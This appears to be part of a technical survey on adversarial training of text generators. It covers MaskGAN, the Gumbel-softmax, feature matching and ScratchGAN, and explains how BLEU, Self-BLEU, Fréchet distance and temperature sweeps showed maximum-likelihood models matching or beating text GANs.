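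The reward for a word is log D. Unlike D itself, this keeps distinguishing between bad words when all the scores are low: log 0.01 is −4.6 and log 0.001 is −6.9. A third network, the critic, predicts the total reward still to come, and the update for each word is

$$(R_t-b_t)\,\nabla\log Q(x_t\mid\text{context})$$

where R_t is the sum of the rewards from that word onwards, with later ones discounted, and b_t is the critic's prediction. A word becomes more likely only if the text turns out better than predicted. Fedus and colleagues found that the critic reduced the variance of the gradient by a factor of ten.

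The MaskGAN paper compared its model with the same network trained by maximum likelihood, with both writing complete texts from no context. Paid raters preferred MaskGAN's film reviews in 44% of comparisons and the other model's in 18%. On shorter news snippets, they preferred MaskGAN to the other model by 35% to 26%, and to SeqGAN by 37% to 32%. They preferred real film reviews to MaskGAN's by 62% to 17%.

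Fedus and colleagues also looked for mode collapse and found some. In MaskGAN's output, 88.2% of four-word sequences were unique, compared with 92.6% for the maximum likelihood version. More worryingly, the final model's perplexity on real text was 400, whereas pretraining had brought it down to 55 on news and 87 on film reviews. The model that raters preferred therefore gave a typical real word a probability of 1 in 400. The researchers reasonably treat this as evidence that perplexity is a poor guide to sample quality, but a model that had stopped producing much of the range of real text would also have high perplexity.

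### Mixtures in place of words

Policy gradients avoid the need for a gradient through the words, but another approach is to replace each word with a continuous approximation that a gradient can pass through. According to *Improving Missing Data Imputation with Deep Generative Models* (2019), two groups independently proposed the Gumbel-softmax for this in 2016, both while working on a non-adversarial type of generative model. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato applied it to adversarial training in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016).

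The technique relies on a way of sampling that keeps the randomness outside the network. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the probabilities of the words in the vocabulary. For each word, draw a random number u between 0 and 1, compute g = −log(−log u), and add g to the logarithm of the word's probability. The word with the highest total is then an exact sample from the distribution. Picking the highest total blocks the gradient, so the Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a softmax at temperature τ:

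$$b_i=\frac{\exp\left((\log a_i+g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left((\log a_j+g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

Suppose three words have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise values are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives the second word the highest total. At τ = 5 the output is the mixture 0.37, 0.39, 0.24, at τ = 1 it is 0.43, 0.53, 0.04, and at τ = 0.1 it is 0.11, 0.89, 0.00. The discriminator receives this mixture as a weighted average of word vectors. If a little more of the second word would raise the score, training can use the gradient to shift the generator that way.

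The drawback is that real text never contains mixtures. Each position in a real sentence is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the word that appears and 0 for all others. A discriminator can therefore separate real from generated text by checking whether any entry equals 1, without learning anything about language. Rajeswar, Subramanian and colleagues acknowledged this danger in their own, similar method in *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language* (2017).

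Lowering τ brings the mixtures closer to single words, but it also brings back the original problem. In the example, at τ = 0.01, a small change in the second word's log-probability changes its share of the mixture by only about a ten-millionth of that amount. In a rare draw where two words nearly tie, the share can change by up to 25 times the amount. The gradient is therefore close to zero most of the time and occasionally very large. At any higher temperature, the generator trains on mixtures but must produce words in use. In early 2018, Fedus and colleagues judged that such approximations had not yet given strong results in text GANs.

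The best-known attempt to change that was RelGAN, which Nie and colleagues released later the same year. It combined the Gumbel-softmax with a generator that used a relational memory instead of a plain LSTM. According to *Adversarial System Variant Approximation to Quantify Process Model Generalization* (2020), such a memory stores information in separate compartments and learns how they interact. That paper adopted RelGAN because it outperformed other text GANs.

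*Adversarial Sub-sequence for Text Generation* (2019) shows that those results could reveal little about variety. It modified RelGAN's training and compared the two versions on image captions at the same temperature. Their BLEU scores were very close, but the modified version had a much lower NLL on real captions throughout training, so the original covered real text less well and BLEU did not show it. The quality was also open to doubt. A RelGAN news sample in the paper begins "the human body of state 's for the first time in the year".

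### Comparing features and hidden states

Other researchers had the generator match what a network computes from text. In TextGAN, by Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Feature Matching for Text Generation*, the discriminator still learns to judge origin, but the generator ignores its verdict. It learns to make the feature vectors of its sentences, as a group, resemble those of real ones. The measure is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

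$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

In this formula, x and x′ are features of real sentences, y and y′ are features of generated ones, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. The middle term penalises repetition. Suppose real text consists of two very different sentences that appear equally often. A generator that writes only one of them has an MMD² of 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, while a generator that writes both equally often has 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. An ordinary discriminator sees one sentence at a time and can respond to repetition only after further training.

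Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the comparison is reliable only if the batch is large relative to the number of features, and it rarely is. They proposed compressing the features or keeping running averages over several batches. They reported better scores than related methods, but TextGAN's captions, such as "a cat that is standing on the corner of water", are locally fluent but confused as a whole, like SeqGAN's.

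FM-GAN kept the idea and changed the distance. *Adversarial Text Generation via Feature-Mover's Distance* (2018) computes the cheapest way of moving the generated feature vectors onto the real ones:

$$\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,c(f_i,f'_j)$$

T_ij is the amount moved between real sentence i and generated sentence j, c is the cost per unit, and every sentence in a batch must give or receive an equal share. Repeating one sentence also raises the total cost here, because some of the copies must be matched to distant real sentences. The discriminator learns features that raise the cost, and the generator learns to lower it. FM-GAN still needs soft mixtures of words to carry the gradient from the features to the generator.

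In both systems the features keep changing as the discriminator learns. *Learning Implicit Text Generation via Feature Matching* (2020) removed the adversary and matched the features of a fixed network such as BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text.

*Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016), the earliest of these methods, targets exposure bias. It runs the same recurrent network in two ways, once reading real text and once reading its own output. The discriminator takes the network's hidden states, which are running summaries of the prefix, and predicts which kind of run they come from. Because hidden states are continuous, the gradient can flow back and make the two kinds of run more alike. The discriminator does not assess whether the words look real, and Fedus and colleagues objected that making the hidden states behave predictably does not directly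 reward good sentences.

Lamb and colleagues applied the method to text, raw audio of voices, handwriting and images. They found that adversarial training complemented maximum likelihood training by acting as a regulariser, a constraint that helps a model to generalise. It raised the likelihood of unseen text on a character-level version of the Penn Treebank.

### A trick with short sentences, and a quarrel

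Rajeswar and colleagues wanted to train on an adversarial objective alone, without pretraining. Their generator turns random noise into a sequence of probability distributions, one for each position, and passes them directly to the discriminator. Because it samples no words during training, the gradient can pass from the discriminator back to the generator.

They mostly used the Wasserstein objective to stop the discriminator from identifying real text just by its one-hot vectors. The discriminator outputs a score of any size instead of a probability, and is trained to make the average score of real text exceed that of generated text by as much as possible. A limit on how steeply the score can change keeps it from jumping between nearly identical inputs. This gives the generator a useful gradient even when the discriminator separates the two kinds of text perfectly.

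They tested variants of the method on sentences from a small artificial grammar. With the ordinary objective, 99% of the five-word sentences were grammatical, but none of the eleven-word sentences were. Every variant that succeeded at eleven words limited how steeply the discriminator's score could change, including one that kept the ordinary objective, so this limit seems to matter more than the Wasserstein distance. The most accurate variant produced sentences that were 99.3% grammatical but only 65% distinct. For another variant, 96.3% were grammatical and 99.5% were distinct.

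Real English was harder to generate. Some word-level samples were good ("An opposition was growing in China"), but the character-level model, which also had to learn spelling, wrote "The gry timers was faller" and "But in a linter a revent". Rajeswar and colleagues nevertheless described both models' output as realistic sentences, though they conceded in their abstract that adversarial methods "still lag far behind likelihood based methods".

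In June 2017 Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, attacked the paper in a 3,500-word blog post. Synced's *Deep Learning Paper Sparks Online Feud!* (2017) covered the argument. Goldberg first objected that the title promised natural language but the paper delivered much less. He suggested "A Slightly Better Trick for Adversarial Training of Short Discrete Sequences" and added that it only somewhat worked. He doubted the value of pushing the generator towards near-one-hot outputs. He also argued that the artificial grammars were a poor stand-in for language, and mocked the sentence "what everything they take everything away from" as ungrammatical. He worried most that a weak paper from a famous laboratory, Montreal's MILA, would collect citations and become a standard reference.

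Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, answered that fields need time to learn each other's methods and defended posting papers before review, but he did not rebut the technical criticisms. Synced reported on 16 June that Subramanian, Rajeswar and colleagues had not officially responded. In August they published the paper under the same title at a workshop in Vancouver.

Ehud Reiter, a specialist in natural-language generation, thought the problem went well beyond one paper. In *Response to Goldberg's Blog on Deep Learning for NLG* (Reiter, 2017), he described a neural text-generation paper at a leading conference that used only BLEU for evaluation. Its output looked worse to him than that of systems from 15 years earlier. He also asked how anyone could assess the worst output of such systems as well as their average output.

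### Likelihood first, quality scores last

Most of these systems began with maximum-likelihood training, the method they were meant to improve on. *Learning Implicit Text Generation via Feature Matching* lists SeqGAN, MaliGAN and RankGAN as starting from a generator already trained this way. LeakGAN's training returned to it repeatedly during the adversarial phase. Fedus and colleagues used it twice, first for ordinary language modelling and then for filling gaps, and chose the best of 500 pretraining runs. To train their recurrent generators without it, Rajeswar and colleagues had to start with five-word sentences and gradually lengthen them.

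The comparisons between systems relied mainly on BLEU and human ratings, both of which reward quality. Chinese poems show how misleading this could be. The table gives BLEU scores for runs of two characters:

| Source of the poems | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 0.739 |
| Real poems, as scored by Yu and colleagues | 0.746 |
| MaliGAN | 0.763 |
| RankGAN | 0.812 |
| Rajeswar and colleagues | 0.878 |
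| LeakGAN | 0.881 |

Each of the later papers printed its score beside SeqGAN's as though the two were comparable, although the test sets were probably not identical. If the scores are comparable, every successor in the table beat the real poems, which scored 0.746. A generator can do that by sticking to common pairs of characters, which real poets do not. Above 0.746, a higher score may therefore mean that the poems have become more conventional, and the researchers had no measure of variety on this test that could have shown whether they had.

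Luck may also have raised the scores. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) complained in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* that papers on new text GANs reported only the score of their best run. Results could depend heavily on the random starting weights and on small changes in the training settings, so a lead over an earlier system might come from a more thorough search for a good run.

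## Measuring quality and diversity together (2018–2019)

A generator that repeats a single sentence from the corpus gets a perfect BLEU score, as *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out. Semeniuta and colleagues observe that human raters also cannot notice when a model keeps writing the same few sentences, because they usually read one sentence at a time. In 2018 and 2019, several groups therefore looked for ways to measure quality and diversity together, and then checked whether text GANs still beat maximum likelihood.

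### Five scores and their blind spots

BLEU-n compares runs of words. For each length k up to n, let p_k be the share of a sentence's k-word runs that also occur in the reference text, which for text GANs is usually the whole test set. The score is the geometric mean of these shares:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}\text{-}n=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose the references are "a man rides a bike" and "a horse stands in a field", and the generator writes "a man rides a horse". Every word and every pair of adjacent words occurs in the references, so BLEU-2 is 1. Two of the three three-word sequences also occur there, but "rides a horse" does not, so BLEU-3 is (1 × 1 × ⅔)^⅓, or 0.87. BLEU doesn't measure whether the sequences fit together into a meaningful sentence, and it gives lower scores to good sentences that combine words in new ways.

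Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a test platform from the laboratory that produced SeqGAN, turned BLEU into a measure of diversity. Their Self-BLEU scores each generated sentence s against the rest of the generated set S and takes the average:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{BLEU}\left(s,\;S\setminus\{s\}\right)$$

A lower Self-BLEU score means more variety. The metric ignores quality, so random strings of words do very well on it. Because real sentences share phrases, the score of real text is a more sensible target than zero. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sentences, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes, and 10,000 sentences require almost 100 million comparisons.

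Published Self-BLEU figures also need some caution. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* reports a bug in the official program, which kept comparing new sentences with the set from its first evaluation. When the researchers corrected this, every model scored 1, presumably because each sentence was now among its own references. On image captions, Zhu and colleagues reported a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.780 for LeakGAN. A month later, Lu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, reported 0.510, although their figures for SeqGAN, MaliGAN, RankGAN and maximum likelihood matched the earlier ones.

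The language-model score works like oracle NLL, but replaces the oracle with a language model trained on real text. Researchers usually report it as the perplexity of the generated sentences under that model. Like oracle NLL, it gives a good score to a generator that repeats a few very likely sentences.

To compute the reverse language-model score, researchers train a new language model on the generated sentences and measure its perplexity on real ones. If the generator never writes about sport, the new model will have high perplexity on real sports reports. Badly written sentences also make poor training material, so the score depends on quality too. Despite its name, the reverse score approximates forward KL, up to a constant. It requires a new model for every generator, and it is affected by that model's flaws and by the number of generated sentences. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues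 warned in *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (2019) that both scores may also favour generators trained as language models.

The Fréchet distance came from image generation, and Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues (2018), in *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*, were the first to apply it to text generators. A pretrained network turns each sentence into a vector, which in their case had 4,096 numbers. The program then fits one multidimensional bell curve to the vectors of real sentences and another to those of generated ones, and computes the distance between the two curves:

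$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here μ is the mean of the vectors, Σ is their covariance, and r and g stand for real and generated. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A generator that always writes the most typical sentence has the right mean but no spread, which increases the distance. But the formula uses only means and covariances. If half the real sentences have a feature value of −1 and half have +1, a generator whose values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gets a perfect score, although most of its sentences fall between the two real groups.

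None of these scores can detect copying. Semeniuta and colleagues point out that a model which memorised the training set and output its sentences at random would score perfectly on the newer measures, and that BLEU has the same problem.

### Damaging real text on purpose

Semeniuta and colleagues damaged real sentences in controlled ways to test which metrics detect which faults. To imitate mode collapse, they took a collection of sentences labelled by topic, drew samples from only some of the topics, and compared them with a set that covered all of them. The Fréchet distance and the reverse language-model score became much worse as topics disappeared. BLEU and Self-BLEU did not detect the loss. Self-BLEU can detect a generator that repeats phrases, but sentences about a single topic need not share many.

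They also removed words at random, which hardly affected BLEU but greatly increased the Fréchet distance. When they swapped words, BLEU changed more than the Fréchet distance, probably because the vectors used to compute that distance depended little on word order. Only the reverse language-model score was sensitive to all three kinds of damage. It required too much computation to use during tuning, so the researchers tuned their models on the Fréchet distance and calculated the reverse score at the end.

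### Three comparisons from 2018

Cífka and colleagues compared autoencoders, which compress a sentence into a vector and reconstruct the sentence from it. An autoencoder can also generate a new sentence from a random vector. Some of the models had a discriminator that took only vectors as input, not text, and classified each one as coming from the encoder or from a chosen random distribution. They trained the models on 200,000 one-sentence news summaries.

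The most fluent model was a variational autoencoder, which has no adversary. Human raters gave its sentences 3.46 out of 5, compared with 2.69 for an ordinary language model and 4.42 for real sentences. But its sentences were easier to predict than real ones. A language model trained on real news had a cross-entropy of 65.5 on them and 75.4 on real sentences, which the researchers took as a clear sign of mode collapse. Another version of the autoencoder produced even more predictable sentences, with a cross-entropy of 59.6. A language model trained on those sentences had a cross-entropy of 112.2 on real ones, compared with 73.1 for a model trained on real sentences.

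(The paper calls the reverse language-model score "forward cross entropy" and the ordinary one "reverse cross entropy", the opposite of most later usage.)

How much the discriminator helped depended on the type of autoencoder. It made almost no difference when the design already confined the vectors to the surface of a sphere. Two otherwise similar models of this type had Fréchet distances of 0.6632 with a discriminator and 0.6635 without one. When nothing else constrained the vectors, adding a discriminator reduced the distance from 3.08 to 1.14, but the model still wrote poor sentences. The language model had the lowest distance, 0.6267. The fluency ratings may partly reflect how the models chose their words. The autoencoders took the most probable word at every step and got their variety from the random vector. A language model has no such vector, so it must draw words at random to write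 different sentences.

Semeniuta and colleagues then tested text GANs directly by comparing the individual techniques in SeqGAN and LeakGAN on about 600,000 short, simple sentences. For each model, they searched for good settings over 100 trials, retrained it seven times with the best settings, and reported the average, which removed the advantage of a single lucky run. The table shows the language model, a SeqGAN without rollouts, and a GAN that passes mixtures of words to its discriminator.

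| Score | Language model | SeqGAN without rollouts | GAN with word mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (higher is better) | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.197 |
| Self-BLEU-4 (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Language-model score (lower is better) | 28.7 | 27.1 | 221 |
| Reverse language-model score (lower is better) | 80.3 | 94.6 | 2,273 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 0.273 | 0.316 | 1.464 |
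| Human rating, 1 to 5 | 3.37 | 3.49 | 1.40 |

The GAN with word mixtures nearly matched the language model on BLEU but was far behind on every other score, and its samples include "a young woman is sitting on a into into". SeqGAN beat the language model on BLEU, language-model score and human rating, although its lead in the ratings was smaller than the variation between runs. But it wrote about 20% fewer distinct four-word sequences and did worse on the reverse score, so it seems to have gained a little quality and lost a good deal of variety. The researchers concluded that no GAN was convincingly better than the language model, and that the language model was not convincingly better than this version of SeqGAN either.

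In *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018) wanted a single number for comparing models directly. They trained character-level generators on Wikipedia text and measured bits per character, the average of −log₂ of the probability that a model gives to the next real character. Some GANs output characters but not probabilities. For these, the researchers gave the generator a real prefix, sampled the next character 2,000 times, and used the frequencies as probabilities.

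SeqGAN scored 1.85 bits per character after maximum likelihood pretraining and 1.99 after adversarial training, so the probability it gave to a typical real character fell from 28% to 25%. A GAN without pretraining scored 3.31, and uniform guessing scores 4.75. The best language models of the time reached 1.19, but they were much stronger networks, so it is fairer to compare SeqGAN before and after adversarial training. The test also gives the generator real prefixes, which removes exposure bias, the problem that adversarial training was supposed to solve. It can show that SeqGAN covered real text less well after adversarial training, but not that its samples were worse.

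### The temperature sweep

It is often unclear which of two models is better from one quality score and one diversity score for each. Suppose model A has a BLEU of 0.30 and a Self-BLEU of 0.50, while model B has 0.20 and 0.30. Model A writes better sentences, but model B's are more varied. Lowering B's temperature makes its sentences less varied. If B's BLEU is 0.35 when its Self-BLEU reaches 0.50, B is the better model at that level of variety, and A only looked better because its distribution was sharper.

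Caccia and colleagues turned this into a procedure, the temperature sweep. They sampled from each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, which gives a curve for each model. If one model has higher quality at every level of diversity, it is better whatever balance the user wants. If the curves cross, the better model depends on whether the user needs quality or diversity more.

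Tuning every published text GAN would have taken too much computation, and the researchers found that most of the official implementations were prone to extreme mode collapse. So they built RL-GAN, whose discriminator, like SeqGAN's, judged whether text was real or generated. They could switch on or off the main improvements from earlier papers (maximum likelihood pretraining, LeakGAN's leaked features, a score for every word, a learned baseline, an entropy bonus, and alternating adversarial and likelihood training), and they ran 300 trials to find the best combination. They trained the MLE model using the same code with adversarial training switched off, and gave it a sixth as many trials.

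Lowering the MLE model's temperature was enough to overturn the published ranking on SeqGAN's artificial language. The published oracle NLL, the average surprise of generated sequences under the oracle, was 8.74 for SeqGAN and 7.04 for LeakGAN. The MLE model scored 9.40 at temperature 1 and 5.50 at temperature 0.4. At 0.001 it scored 4.58, but generated almost the same sequence every time. Guo and colleagues had measured 5.75 for the oracle's own sequences. If the two oracles were comparable, the MLE model's output at temperature 0.4 was already more predictable than the language it was meant to imitate, so its lower score reflected a loss of variety.

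The figure of 9.40 is a little odd, because the SeqGAN paper reported 9.038 for maximum likelihood. That difference of 0.36 is larger than the 0.30 gain over maximum likelihood that the paper reported for SeqGAN. The cause is unclear, though the groups may have used oracles with different random weights. The discrepancy cannot have produced the result in favour of maximum likelihood, since it makes the maximum-likelihood model look worse at temperature 1.

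Caccia and colleagues next plotted oracle NLL against the generator's NLL on unseen oracle sequences. The second measure rises when a generator loses variety. RL-GAN did better than the official SeqGAN and LeakGAN programs, and the MLE model did better than all three over the whole range. The second measure somewhat favours the MLE model, because maximum likelihood training minimises the same quantity.

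For real text they used EMNLP 2017 News, the collection of news sentences on which Lu and colleagues had compared earlier systems. The table combines figures from both papers. The rows for the GANs and for MLE at temperature 1 come from Lu and colleagues.

| Source of the sentences | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real training text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
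| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| MLE, temperature 1 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| MLE, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

At temperature 1, MLE did better than SeqGAN, MaliGAN and RankGAN on both scores. It tied with TextGAN on BLEU-5, but TextGAN kept repeating nearly the same phrases. Only LeakGAN had higher quality and lower variety than MLE. At temperature 0.8, MLE beat LeakGAN on both scores, including when they were computed on runs of up to two, three and four words. On image captions, both models had a BLEU-5 of 0.21, but MLE's output was more varied, with a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.38 against LeakGAN's 0.51.

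The table gives results for each GAN at only one setting, so we can't tell from it how well LeakGAN might have done at another temperature. Caccia and colleagues did vary the temperature for RL-GAN and for FM-GAN, which matches sentence features instead of using reinforcement learning. FM-GAN generates text from a random vector, so they also reduced the randomness of that vector to get the best results they could. MLE still did better, and it also led everywhere when they replaced BLEU and Self-BLEU with the language-model score and its reverse.

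### Did the measures decide the result?

Caccia and colleagues acknowledge that BLEU is a weak basis for the comparison. At a temperature of about 0.95, their MLE model matched real text on BLEU but produced phrases such as "it's no more than the amount of money we have of the decades". To get consistently good samples, they had to lower the temperature until the model's BLEU-5 score was twice that of real text.

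Adding Self-BLEU does not fix this problem. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tested a 5-gram model, an old technique that predicts each word from the four before it. Its samples were very poor, but its BLEU-5 (0.2067) and Self-BLEU-5 (0.1973) were both close to the 0.2073 that real news scored on each measure. The BLEU table alone therefore cannot show that MLE produces better news text than LeakGAN. The language-model scores support the same ranking, but they may be biased towards language models, so the Fréchet distance is a useful further check.

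It supports MLE in most cases. Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019), in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*, compared MLE with SeqGAN, MaliGAN and RankGAN on captions, news, film reviews and the artificial language. They computed the Fréchet distance from the features of BERT, and introduced a second measure, MS-Jaccard, which compares how often each run of words g occurs per sentence in real and generated text:

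$$\frac{\sum_g \min\{C_r(g),\,C_g(g)\}}{\sum_g \max\{C_r(g),\,C_g(g)\}}$$

C_r and C_g are the frequencies in real and generated text. The full score is a geometric mean over several run lengths. If a generator overuses a phrase, the denominator grows but the numerator does not, so the score falls.

On captions, RankGAN had a higher BLEU-5 than MLE (0.376 against 0.334), but a much lower MS-Jaccard score (0.147 against 0.210) and a Fréchet distance nearly twice as large (3.57 against 1.97). MLE did best on the joint measures on all four datasets, and the study's temperature sweeps gave nearly the same ranking. The study used the test platform's standard settings for every model, so the GANs did not get the careful tuning that RL-GAN had. The measures outlasted the systems they were designed for. *Improving Diversity of Commonsense Generation by Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*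 (2024) still uses Self-BLEU and the BERT-based Fréchet distance.

De Masson d'Autume's group at DeepMind, however, trained a GAN without any maximum likelihood pretraining that had a slightly better Fréchet distance than MLE on WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia text, though the group had also used this distance to choose its best models. When trained on news, the same method had a perplexity of 154 on real text, compared with 42 for MLE, so it covered real text much less well. The group described the two methods as comparable overall.

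*Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) also has some claim to have beaten MLE. Its text GAN rewards the generator when a discriminator judges its new sentence better than its earlier ones. The paper adds oracle NLL to the NLL of real sequences under the generator, so a model that gains quality but loses an equal amount of diversity does not improve its total. SeqGAN, RankGAN, MaliGAN and MLE all scored between 15.00 and 15.03, and the new system scored 14.29 (lower is better). But the researchers did not sweep the temperature, so it is unclear whether MLE at a lower temperature would have done as well. On news text, their system had better BLEU scores than MLE but a worse Fréchet distance (0.137 against 0.079).

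### Sharpening words and sharpening sentences

Another objection is that lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each word separately, which differs from making likely sentences more likely. Suppose a model starts with "The" 60% of the time and then picks one of ten equally likely endings, so each of these sentences has a probability of 0.06. The other 40% of the time, it starts with "Yes" and always writes the same sentence. At temperature 0.5, the usual procedure squares the probabilities of the first word and rescales them, which raises the probability of "The" to 69%. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole sentences would instead reduce it to 18%, because the "Yes" sentence is much more likely than any other. Caccia and colleagues note that the usual procedure removes too much variety from the beginnings of sentences.

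Applying a temperature to whole sentences is not feasible, because it requires rescaling the probability of every possible sentence. The researchers tried two approximations. Generator rejection sampling generates many sentences and keeps only those with a high enough probability under the model. In the example, a threshold of 0.1 would keep only the "Yes" sentence. Stochastic beam search with a beam of size k starts with k sampled first words. At each step, it samples k continuations of each unfinished sentence and keeps the k most likely of the k² results.

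Both methods gave a slightly better balance of quality and variety than temperature did, so the objection is correct, but MLE still beat RL-GAN with either method. Neither was practical for drawing full curves, because rejection sampling became exponentially slower as the threshold rose, and even going from a beam of one to a beam of two caused a large jump in quality and loss of variety. Caccia and colleagues also let a discriminator decide which sentences to reject, but even the best discriminator from a search of 100 trials barely changed the quality or variety of the output.

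### A sharp loss of entropy

Caccia and colleagues measured how well RL-GAN's generator predicted unseen real text during training. Its loss on that text jumped as soon as maximum likelihood training ended and adversarial updates began, which they interpreted as a drastic fall in the entropy of its output. Later work on noisy gradients looked for the causes. Lowering the temperature also reduces entropy, and the temperature sweeps showed that it improved quality more than adversarial training did for the same reduction in variety. Someone who compared only sample quality at temperature 1 could easily have mistaken the adversarial model's lower entropy for better learning.

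Guo and colleagues had suggested raising the temperature during training to get more varied output. Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in their training temperature, and found that higher temperatures led to less variety. A generator can cancel a training temperature of 2 by doubling its scores for every word. When it later generates text at temperature 1, the doubled scores have the same effect as a temperature of 0.5.

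The best versions of RL-GAN had the smallest learning rates and considerable pretraining, so adversarial training had changed them relatively little. Semeniuta and colleagues had also found that, when they tuned their GANs on the Fréchet distance, the best results came with the lowest generator learning rate after pretraining, "which corresponds to not performing GAN training at all".

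## Noisy gradients and narrowing output (2019–2020)

Work in 2019 and 2020 pointed to two reasons why adversarial training had improved text generators so little. The policy gradient is so noisy that a single update carries little information about which words were better, and the objective does almost nothing to keep the generator's output varied. Several groups tried to fix these problems, and a few reported results equal to or slightly better than those of maximum likelihood training.

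### How much noise

Suppose a generator chooses between two words, each with probability 0.5. The discriminator gives the first a reward of 0.52 and the second 0.48, so training should slightly raise the first word's logit, its score before the softmax. If the generator draws the first word, REINFORCE changes that logit by 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.26. If it draws the second, the change is 0.48 × (−0.5) = −0.24. The average change is 0.01, which is correct, but each update misses it by 0.25, and half of the updates lower the logit when they should raise it.

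Averaging n updates reduces the typical error to 0.25/√n. With a batch of 64, the error is 0.031, about three times the signal. Even with 625 samples, the error is 0.01, as large as the signal.

Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the rewards solves the problem in this case. The rewards become 0.02 and −0.02, and the updates become 0.02 × 0.5 and −0.02 × (−0.5). Both updates equal 0.01, so one sample is enough.

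With only two words, some baseline always removes all the noise. A real vocabulary has thousands of words with different rewards, and no single baseline can remove the noise from all of them. Rare words are also hard to learn. Suppose a word with probability 0.001 earns 0.52 and every other word earns 0.50. With a baseline of 0.50, the other words cause no noise, but the generator draws the better word only about once in 1,000 samples and learns nothing about that word until it does.

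Longer sentences make the gradient noisier because one reward covers many word choices. For example, a sentence might have 20 positions with two equally likely words at each, and a reward that starts at 0.5 and rises or falls by 0.02 with each choice. With a baseline of 0.5, the signal for the first position is 0.01, but the other 19 choices add noise with a standard deviation of 0.044. The generator must average about 19 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the signal, and this number grows in proportion to sentence length. In practice, the rewards also shift during training because the discriminator keeps learning.

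### ScratchGAN

Earlier text GANs mostly avoided the noise by starting from a good maximum likelihood model and changing it little. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues attacked the noise directly in ScratchGAN, their text GAN without maximum likelihood pretraining. Its discriminator is a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word. After each word, it estimates the probability D that the text so far comes from a real sentence, and the generator receives the reward

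$$r_t=2D(x_1,\dots,x_t)-1$$

ScratchGAN's reward for each word lies between −1 and 1, and is zero when the discriminator cannot tell whether the word is real or generated. An untrained generator can receive some reward for a plausible first word even if the rest of the sentence is nonsense, whereas a discriminator that scores only whole sentences would reject everything it produces. One pass of the discriminator gives the rewards for all the words, so ScratchGAN also avoids generating the hundreds of extra words that SeqGAN needs for its rollouts.

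As in MaskGAN, each word's update uses its own reward plus later rewards, discounted by a factor γ per step. The program subtracts a running average of past rewards as a baseline. The best value of γ was 0.79 on Wikipedia text but only 0.23 on news text, where a reward three words later counted for about 1%. A low γ removes much of the noise from later choices, but the generator then learns little about how a word affects the rest of the sentence.

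The researchers started from a system like SeqGAN without pretraining and added their changes one at a time. Larger batches, of 512 sentences per update on news and 768 on Wikipedia, helped most. In the two-word example, a batch of 512 would bring the noise down to about the size of the signal. The next most useful change was regularising the discriminator, which kept it from memorising the training sentences. Together, the changes reduced the Fréchet distance on news from 0.084 to 0.015. The running-average baseline helped only on some datasets, perhaps because a reward between −1 and 1 is already roughly centred on zero.

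Training was also unusually stable. In 50 runs with different random seeds, the distance averaged 0.018 with a standard deviation of 0.0008, and no run diverged or collapsed. The paper also reports that neither using an ensemble of discriminators nor training against past versions of the networks improved results. Giving the discriminator five steps for every generator step failed, and on small datasets such as the Penn Treebank the discriminator soon overfitted.

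At the start of training, the generator produced strings such as "because kicking firm transparency accommodation Tim earnings". By the end it produced "our job quickly learn the shape and get on that way", which is much better but still ungrammatical. The maximum likelihood model's samples, such as "I'd like food to be now", had similar faults.

ScratchGAN scored slightly better than the maximum likelihood model on Fréchet distance for both news and Wikipedia text. However, its language-model score, reverse language-model score and high perplexity on real news suggested that its samples were less diverse. The researchers concluded that ScratchGAN gave up some local consistency for slightly better global consistency. Its samples also shared fewer runs of five or more words with the training text than unseen real sentences did. This rules out wholesale copying, but may mean that the generator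 had not learned many stock phrases.

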